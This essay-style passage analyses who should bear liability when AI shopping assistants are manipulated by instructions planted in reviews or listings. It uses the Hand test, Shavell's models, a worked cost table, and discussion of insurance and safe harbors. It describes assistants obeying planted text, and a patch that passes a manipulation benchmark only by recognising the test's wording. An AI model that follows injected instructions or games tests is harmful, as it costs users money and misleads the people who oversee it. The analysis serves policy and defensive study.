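In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) first imagine a world where people know everything and bargain for free. Efficiency there would not depend on who was liable, because whoever bore a loss would pay the person who could prevent it most cheaply to do so. Real bargaining is costly, so they recommend placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily find that party and pay them to prevent accidents.

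Who can best prevent a manipulated purchase depends on the manipulation. A developer can train a model once to ignore planted instructions, which protects the users of every assistant built on it. A marketplace can usually stop fake reviews more cheaply, because it knows which reviewers bought the product. The provider can look up a safety certificate, and only the provider can turn down a seller's $5. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party without exposure will invest too little. It adds that the person who approves the last step is currently exposed, while the designer of the retrieval system that caused the error is not. The heater's buyer is in the same position as the person who approves the last step.

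Learned Hand's test, from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), applies similar reasoning to one defendant at a time. In 1944 workers from a tug carelessly retied some barges in New York harbor. Several drifted away, and a tanker's propeller tore a hole in one, which sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, since wartime traffic made an accident fairly likely. He left open whether the attendant also had to stay at night. By the same logic, an assistant that buys a paperback from a large shop needs less checking than one that buys an electrical appliance from an unknown seller.

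### Care, activity and what users know

Economists state Hand's idea slightly differently. Suppose a business spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best amount of care for society minimizes the total x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the business pays for both the care and the harm, so it chooses that amount. Under negligence it can avoid liability by spending what the courts require. If the courts require the best amount, the business spends the same under either rule, as Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008).

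Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of a risky activity they allow. Shavell (1980), *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrates this with taxis. Careful drivers still have some accidents, but under negligence they owe nothing for them. Fares therefore leave out the cost of those accidents, and people take too many taxi rides. Under strict liability, fares rise to cover that cost, and people take fewer rides. For an AI provider, the activity is the number and kind of purchases its assistant makes.

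An assistant's victims are its customers, who could in theory go elsewhere, whereas pedestrians hit by a taxi are strangers to the driver. Shavell gives the example of restaurants whose food may poison diners. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, the dirty ones lose business and liability is unnecessary. If diners know only the average risk, a clean restaurant can't charge more for its cleanliness, and all the restaurants take too little care. Most people who use shopping assistants don't know even the average risk. They may have heard that assistants can be fooled, but they can't tell which provider's assistant is fooled most often.

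### A model with 10 million purchases

Suppose a provider's assistant makes 10 million purchases a year. Manipulation makes 2 in every 1,000 of them harmful, and each of the 20,000 victims loses $100, so the harm is $2.0 million a year. Defense 1, perhaps a more resistant model, costs $0.4 million a year and cuts the harm to $0.5 million. Adding Defense 2, perhaps an automatic check of safety certificates, costs another $0.8 million a year and cuts the harm to $0.2 million.

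| Defenses | Cost of defenses | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Defense 1 | $0.4m | $0.5m | $0.9m |
| Defenses 1 and 2 | $1.2m | $0.2m | $1.4m |

Defense 1 alone gives the lowest total, because adding defense 2 would cost $0.8 million and prevent only $0.3 million of harm. A court could easily miss this if it applied Hand's test to both defenses as a package, since together they cost $1.2 million and prevent $1.8 million of harm. The test works only if the court applies it to each additional defense separately.

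Under strict liability, the provider pays for its defenses and for all the harm, so it minimizes the total in the last column by installing defense 1. Suppose instead that the rule is negligence and courts require only defense 1. The provider would still install it, because spending $0.4 million on the defense spares it $2.0 million in damages. The provider bears the remaining $0.5 million of harm under strict liability, but the 5,000 harmed users bear it under negligence.

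The provider's costs per purchase are 9 cents under strict liability and 4 cents under negligence. If it passes these costs on, users pay 5 cents more under strict liability and are in effect insured against a $100 loss. For losses of this size, the choice between the rules does not matter much. Shavell (2018) argues that strict liability can add little where an activity is safe once people take due care.

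The choice of rule matters more for research. Shavell notes that courts find it hard to include research and development in a negligence standard. Suppose a provider could develop defense 3, which costs $0.1 million a year and cuts the remaining annual harm from $0.5 million to $0.2 million. Under strict liability, the provider gains a net $0.2 million a year. Under negligence it gains nothing, because it already owes no damages, and courts may respond by raising the standard of care. Since manipulators keep inventing new wordings, this is a good argument for strict liability.

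### When only one victim in ten collects

These results assume that every victim is compensated. If only 10% are, a strictly liable provider would pay $0.2 million in damages with no defenses, or $0.45 million with defense 1 ($0.4 million for the defense and $0.05 million in damages), so it adopts no defense. Under negligence, it would pay either $0.2 million in damages or $0.4 million for the defense, so it again adopts none.

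Let q be the share of victims who collect. Under strict liability, defense 1 saves the provider money when 0.4 + 0.5q is less than 2.0q, which means q must exceed about 27%. Under negligence, it saves money when 0.4 is less than 2.0q, which means q must exceed 20%. The negligence threshold is lower because a provider that meets the standard owes nothing, even for the harm that defense 1 fails to prevent.

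The 20% threshold depends on how courts handle causation. Defense 1 would have saved 15,000 of the 20,000 victims, while the other 5,000 would have lost their money anyway. If nobody can tell the two groups apart, each victim can show a 75% chance that the missing defense would have prevented their loss, which is enough to win. If courts can identify the 5,000 from good records, the careless provider owes only the other 15,000, and the threshold rises to 27% here too.

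Nobody seems to have measured what share of victims of manipulated assistants collect anything from the provider, but it is surely far below 20%. Most would never learn of the manipulation, and arbitration clauses and class-action waivers make a $100 claim hardly worth bringing. Even the model's assumption that a claim exists is generous, since American tort law usually excludes purely financial losses.

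One remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q. With q at 10%, each victim who collects would receive $1,000 instead of $100. The provider would then owe $2.0 million without defenses and $0.5 million with defense 1, the same as if every victim had collected $100. It would install defense 1 under either rule.

A fixed multiplier can make a provider owe more than the harm, however, because more people will claim $1,000 than $100. If half of all victims collected at the tenfold rate, a strictly liable provider would owe five times the harm. It would pay $2.9 million with defense 1 and $2.2 million with both defenses. It would therefore add defense 2, even though that defense costs more than it saves. A clear negligence standard avoids this problem because defense 1 already ends the provider's liability. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careless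 provider would not face a tenfold award today. A class action or a regulator's refund order can raise q without a multiplier.

Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If all 5,000 remaining victims sued under strict liability, legal costs could add $0.5 million and bring the total to $1.4 million, as much as installing both defenses. Automatic refunds would avoid most of the legal costs. Shavell concludes that only deterrence can justify such an expensive system, because ordinary insurance compensates people more cheaply.

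### What each rule encourages in an assistant

The table assumes that most victims with a valid claim collect.

| Rule | Resisting manipulation | Loyalty to the user | Confirmation steps | Keeping logs | Declining risky purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| User pays | Weak | Weak | Strong | Approvals only | Weak |
| Liability on knowledge | Only after a report | Strong | Weak | Discouraged | Reported listings only |
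| Disclosure duties | None | Moderate | Only if tied to a conflict | Payments only | None |
| Negligence | Up to the standard | Depends on the duty | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Strict liability | Strong | Moderate | Only if they work | Mixed | Strong, perhaps too strong |

Under **immunity**, the provider owes nothing whether or not it buys defense 1, so its only reason to buy it is its reputation. Users notice slow answers and refusals but not a planted review, so the provider does better with a quick, agreeable assistant than with a cautious one. Section 230 also gives the provider a reason to have its assistant quote sellers instead of evaluating them.

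**User pays.** Here too, the provider saves nothing by preventing manipulation, but it wants proof that the user approved each purchase. It will build confirmation screens and keep careful records of who clicked, but few records of what the assistant read. If users spent one extra minute checking each of the 10 million purchases, at $20 an hour, the checking would cost $3.3 million, more than all the harm it could prevent. This weakens the defense that the rule makes users careful. The rule would work better if independent testers published a manipulation score for each assistant, because users could then choose as Shavell's well-informed diners do.

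**Liability based on knowledge.** A provider that must act on what it knows will set up a good complaints desk and remove the listings people report. It also can't claim ignorance if it secretly favors a seller, since it knows about its own deals. But every scan, log and internal test may increase its liability, which gives it a reason to avoid scanning and to delete logs quickly. The "reason to know" standard in the Rytr order helps only if courts ask what a reasonably curious provider would have found. Legislators could also protect providers who search, for example by giving them a few days to act on a scan's results before those results count as knowledge.

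**Disclosure duties.** A provider that takes no money from sellers avoids an unflattering label. Under the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act, it would also avoid a compulsory confirmation step, which is a bigger advantage. Neither the label nor the confirmation step affects planted text. Taking away secret profits would be a stronger remedy, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes proposals to do this to AI companies under the law of unjust enrichment. But if users discover only one secret deal in ten, the provider keeps 90% of the money, so this remedy needs a multiplier too.

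Under a **negligence** rule, the provider will adopt and document whatever precautions a court is likely to recognize as reasonable care. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats robust safeguards, human oversight mechanisms and the choice of training constraints as evidence that a developer met its duty. Of the liability rules, negligence gives providers the strongest incentive to keep logs and run tests, provided the results are good. But it does not discourage purchases that remain risky even with care. Suppose buying an appliance from an unknown seller through the assistant saves the user 50 cents' worth of time but causes an expected loss of 80 cents, even with defense 1 in place. A provider that meets the standard of care will keep making these purchases and collecting its fee.

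**Strict liability.** The provider would stop making those purchases, because it would owe the 80 cents. It would also drop confirmation screens that users click through without reading, since a click would no longer shift the loss. The rule is weaker on logging, because a victim still has to show that manipulation occurred, and a provider with no record of what its assistant read may escape liability. Courts could presume manipulation when the record is missing. *Acting with AI* (2026) prefers fault-based liability where courts can reconstruct how the user and the AI divided the task, but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better where that evidence cannot be obtained.

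### Where the model is too simple

Courts do not set standards as precisely as the model assumes. Shavell credits Richard Craswell and John Calfee with showing in 1986 that legal uncertainty can lead businesses to take too much care. Suppose a provider with defense 1 sees a 50% chance that a court will wrongly demand defense 2 as well. Its expected damages are $0.25 million, so spending $0.8 million on defense 2 is not worthwhile. If damages were five times the harm, its expected damages would be $1.25 million and defense 2 would become worthwhile, so multipliers can worsen the excess care that uncertainty causes. Courts can also err in the provider's favor. If 30% of victims sue and 60% of those win, only 18% collect, which is below both thresholds.

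Mihailis Diamantis has proposed a standard that would not require courts to understand the technology. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes it, an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all humans and AIs doing the same task. The standard is too lenient here. If people shopping for themselves bought bad products 5 times in 1,000, an undefended assistant whose users did so 2 times in 1,000 would probably pass, even though defense 1 would prevent $1.5 million of harm for $0.4 million.

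A strictly liable provider may also refuse too many purchases. Suppose 1 million of the purchases come from unfamiliar sellers and cause $0.3 million of the harm that remains after defense 1. Each purchase is worth $2 in total, of which the provider earns 10 cents. If the provider refuses them all, it gives up $0.1 million in fees and avoids $0.3 million in damages. Society loses $2 million in value to prevent $0.3 million of harm, and honest new sellers lose their customers. Competition limits such refusals, because users notice them and can switch providers. Negligence law limits them less directly, by letting a careful provider make the purchases without owing damages.

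The effect on smaller rivals depends on the rule. If defense 1 costs $0.4 million regardless of a provider's size, a start-up with 100,000 purchases a year should not buy it, since its users' losses total only $20,000. Under strict liability the start-up would pay that $20,000, or 20 cents per purchase, a disadvantage it could survive. A negligence standard copied from large providers would require it to buy the defense, at $4 per purchase. Much of this problem disappears if the start-up can rent a resistant model from a developer that spreads the cost over many customers.

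Some defendants cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A start-up with $20,000 in assets can lose only $20,000 over a $30,000 fire, so it will take less care to prevent one than if it had to pay the full amount. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) makes this point about AI legal services, many of which come from young companies with little money. Possible responses include making a solvent company liable alongside the insolvent one, requiring minimum assets, and regulating safety directly.

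*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether defendants can pay, whether they might escape suit, and what each system costs to run. Providers know much more about their assistants than any agency does, which favors liability. The low claim rate and start-ups' limited ability to pay damages favor regulation. It seems sensible to combine the two, with a regulator requiring testing and courts handling serious injuries.

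The hardest objection to answer is that a provider will improve whatever courts measure. Suppose courts judge care by a public test of planted instructions. A $0.2 million patch can pass the test by recognizing its wording, but prevents only $0.2 million of real harm. Under negligence, the provider buys the patch instead of defense 1 and saves $0.2 million. Under strict liability, the patch would leave it with a bill of $2.0 million, so it would choose defense 1. But strict liability also covers only the harm that victims can prove, and almost no statistics will capture slightly biased advice or a working heater that costs $28 too much.

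### Bargaining between developer and provider

If the law makes the provider liable, the provider can still pay the developer to fix the model. Suppose the developer can supply defense 1 through training for $0.4 million, while the provider would have to spend $0.9 million on filters for the same result. Any price between those figures leaves both better off, so the developer does the work whichever of them is liable. Calabresi and Melamed describe this kind of bargain.

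One large provider can get a developer to train its model against planted instructions more easily than 100 small providers can. This training protects every provider's users, so each small provider would like another to pay for it. A small provider also cannot inspect the training. Making the developer directly liable for harm from planted instructions would therefore be more efficient. The provider should pay for failures that depend on how it set up the assistant, such as letting the assistant buy from unverified sellers.

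*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a similar division. The company that provides the agent would be liable for unsafe automation under its control, purchases the user did not permit, and missing logs. The platform would be liable for carelessness in basic security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a required warning. Under this division, the heater's buyer would not be liable, because they saw no warning. The division is a suggestion, since the paper's economic model does not produce a unique liability rule.

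### Would insurers demand safer assistants?

Most large companies insure against liability, so the premium often matters to them more than the damages. Shavell shows that if insurers can observe care, insurance need not weaken the incentive to take it. In the model, a fair premium under strict liability would be $2.0 million without defenses and $0.5 million with defense 1, so the provider would still install defense 1. If the insurer cannot observe whether the defense is installed, it charges the same premium either way, and the provider has little reason to spend the $0.4 million. Insurers then usually leave part of the loss with the insured company.

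*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers test AI agents and set prices based on the results. It also describes a "rule of two," under which an agent may do at most two of three risky things: process untrusted content, access private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. An assistant that reads strangers' reviews, holds the user's payment details and places orders does all three. Having a person check each order would arguably remove one, so an insurer might charge less for an assistant that asks for this check. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) also proposes charging more for agents that operate more independently, using measurements from inside the model. No insurer could do that yet, because Boddy and Joseph have not tested the measurements they propose.

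For now, American insurers are mostly withdrawing from AI coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Trout and colleagues report that several large insurers have filed their own and that regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers have not checked. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty." Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead writing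 AI cover into their policies explicitly.

Specialist AI policies exist, with limits of up to $50 million, but their wording could leave a provider of shopping assistants without cover for some losses. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding losses from failures of the underlying model, because three developers supply over 80% of the business market and one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once. A start-up whose rented model followed instructions in a planted review might find that its policy excluded the resulting losses. The insurer would also need detailed logs to tell a model failure from a badly configured tool.

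Another clause determines whether related losses count as one claim. Suppose the policy makes the provider pay the first $1,000 of each claim. If the 10,000 heater purchases are separate claims, each $48 loss is below $1,000 and the insurer pays nothing. If they are a single claim, the insurer pays $479,000.

Insurance also influences plaintiffs, who tend to sue insured defendants and word their claims to fit the policy, as Henson observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*. If exclusions spread, lawyers will have less reason to take cases against small providers, and q will fall further.

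Trout and colleagues' optimism about insurance deserves some caution, since the lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and publishes a standard for them. In an earlier, more reserved article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds much less potential for insurers to improve safety in product accidents and small risks, partly because customers already punish unsafe products. That reason applies only partly here, because customers cannot easily punish manipulation they never notice. But insurers will probably pay more attention to fires than to $100 losses. Trout also cites cases in which insurers encouraged box-checking or helped policyholders hide information.

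### Safe harbors for tested assistants

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. For example, a statute could excuse providers whose assistants pass an independent manipulation test. Providers would then know in advance what to do, and would no longer be pushed to buy defense 2 by fear of an unpredictable court.

A voluntary safe harbor attracts providers only if they would otherwise owe more than they would spend to qualify. When 10% of victims collect, a provider without defenses owes $0.2 million, so it will not spend $0.4 million to qualify. If legislators offered the safe harbor without also making claims easier, few companies would join except those that would have met its requirements anyway.

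Choosing a test is also difficult, because a model can do well on one test of manipulation and poorly on another, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. A fixed test would quickly become outdated. According to Trout and colleagues, the international AI management standard ISO 42001 probably changes about every five years and sets no performance benchmarks. They say that AIUC-1, the standard from Trout's company, changes quarterly and requires minimum test scores.

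Presuming that a provider was careful if it had passed a recent test would be safer than giving it full immunity. A victim could overcome the presumption by showing that the provider knew of a weakness the test missed. The provider could also lose this protection if it released a new version without retesting or kept no logs. It would be less certain of avoiding liability than under full immunity, but it would still have a reason to fix problems outside the test.

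### Has liability changed design in other industries?

Liability and insurance have improved safety elsewhere, though the evidence rarely isolates their effect. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because of the fire risk from electrical equipment, and building codes and court decisions gradually incorporated its voluntary tests. In the late 1990s it introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when wiring sparks, and the national electrical code soon required the device. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell roughly 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Better appliances and newer houses may explain part of that fall.

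Anesthesia is a closer parallel to learning from logs. From the 1980s, American anesthesiologists studied insurers' files on closed malpractice cases and found many injuries from breathing problems that nobody had noticed in time. Monitors that detect such problems became standard, and deaths fell sharply. The improvement depended on insurers sharing their records. AI providers would prevent similar improvements if they settled claims confidentially and deleted their logs.

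The best evidence on insolvent companies comes from oil and gas. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that after Texas required producers to post a bond or an equivalent guarantee, about 6% of them, mostly small firms with worse environmental records, left the market, and pollution fell sharply. A similar requirement for providers of shopping assistants might remove some careless start-ups, but also some careful ones that could not afford the guarantee.

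Liability can also discourage useful products. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. Large suppliers then withdrew from the implant business, and Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that new implant inventions fell sharply. An AI developer that had to pay the claims against every bankrupt start-up using its model might likewise refuse to supply the model for shopping tools.

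Evidence from small aircraft, however, suggests that limiting manufacturers' liability can reduce accidents. In 1994, Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most small planes over 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. Pilots can do this because they control the flight, but the heater's buyer can do little about a planted review.

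Some economists doubt that product liability in general is worth its cost. Hylton (2013) cites a 2010 article in which Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell found the case for it weak for a wide range of products, and a reply in which John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defended it. The skeptics' case is stronger for products whose dangers buyers and regulators can already see, but the dangers of a manipulated assistant are hard for them to see.

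### Liability and alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its users and developers intend. Liability can give a company a reason to work on alignment, but a court can fine only the company, which must then train its model to avoid the behavior that creates liability. Riedl and Desai point out that developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that none of these requires a model to put the user's interests ahead of its provider's. They want developers to train for loyalty and disclosure as well. A company that had to repay users for disloyal choices would have a reason to measure loyalty and train for it.

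*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of law enforcement to a system of two AI models. One may gain from giving a persuasive wrong answer, and the other uses resources to audit it. Heavier penalties deter wrong answers, but they also weaken the auditor's incentive to check. The researchers therefore adjust both models' rewards during training. A provider that uses a second model to catch manipulated recommendations could have the same problem. If the checker is rewarded only for catching mistakes, it has little incentive to keep checking an assistant that rarely makes them.

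Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages, even without malice or recklessness, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. The aim is to deter such catastrophes. A shopping assistant that obeys a stranger's sentence in a review might qualify if the plaintiff could prove that the same model would also obey a sentence in an email while managing a company's computers. Models that resist planted text in one setting have often failed in another. Presumably some that fail in one setting would also resist in another, so the purchase of a $48 heater may be weak evidence of what the same model would do elsewhere.
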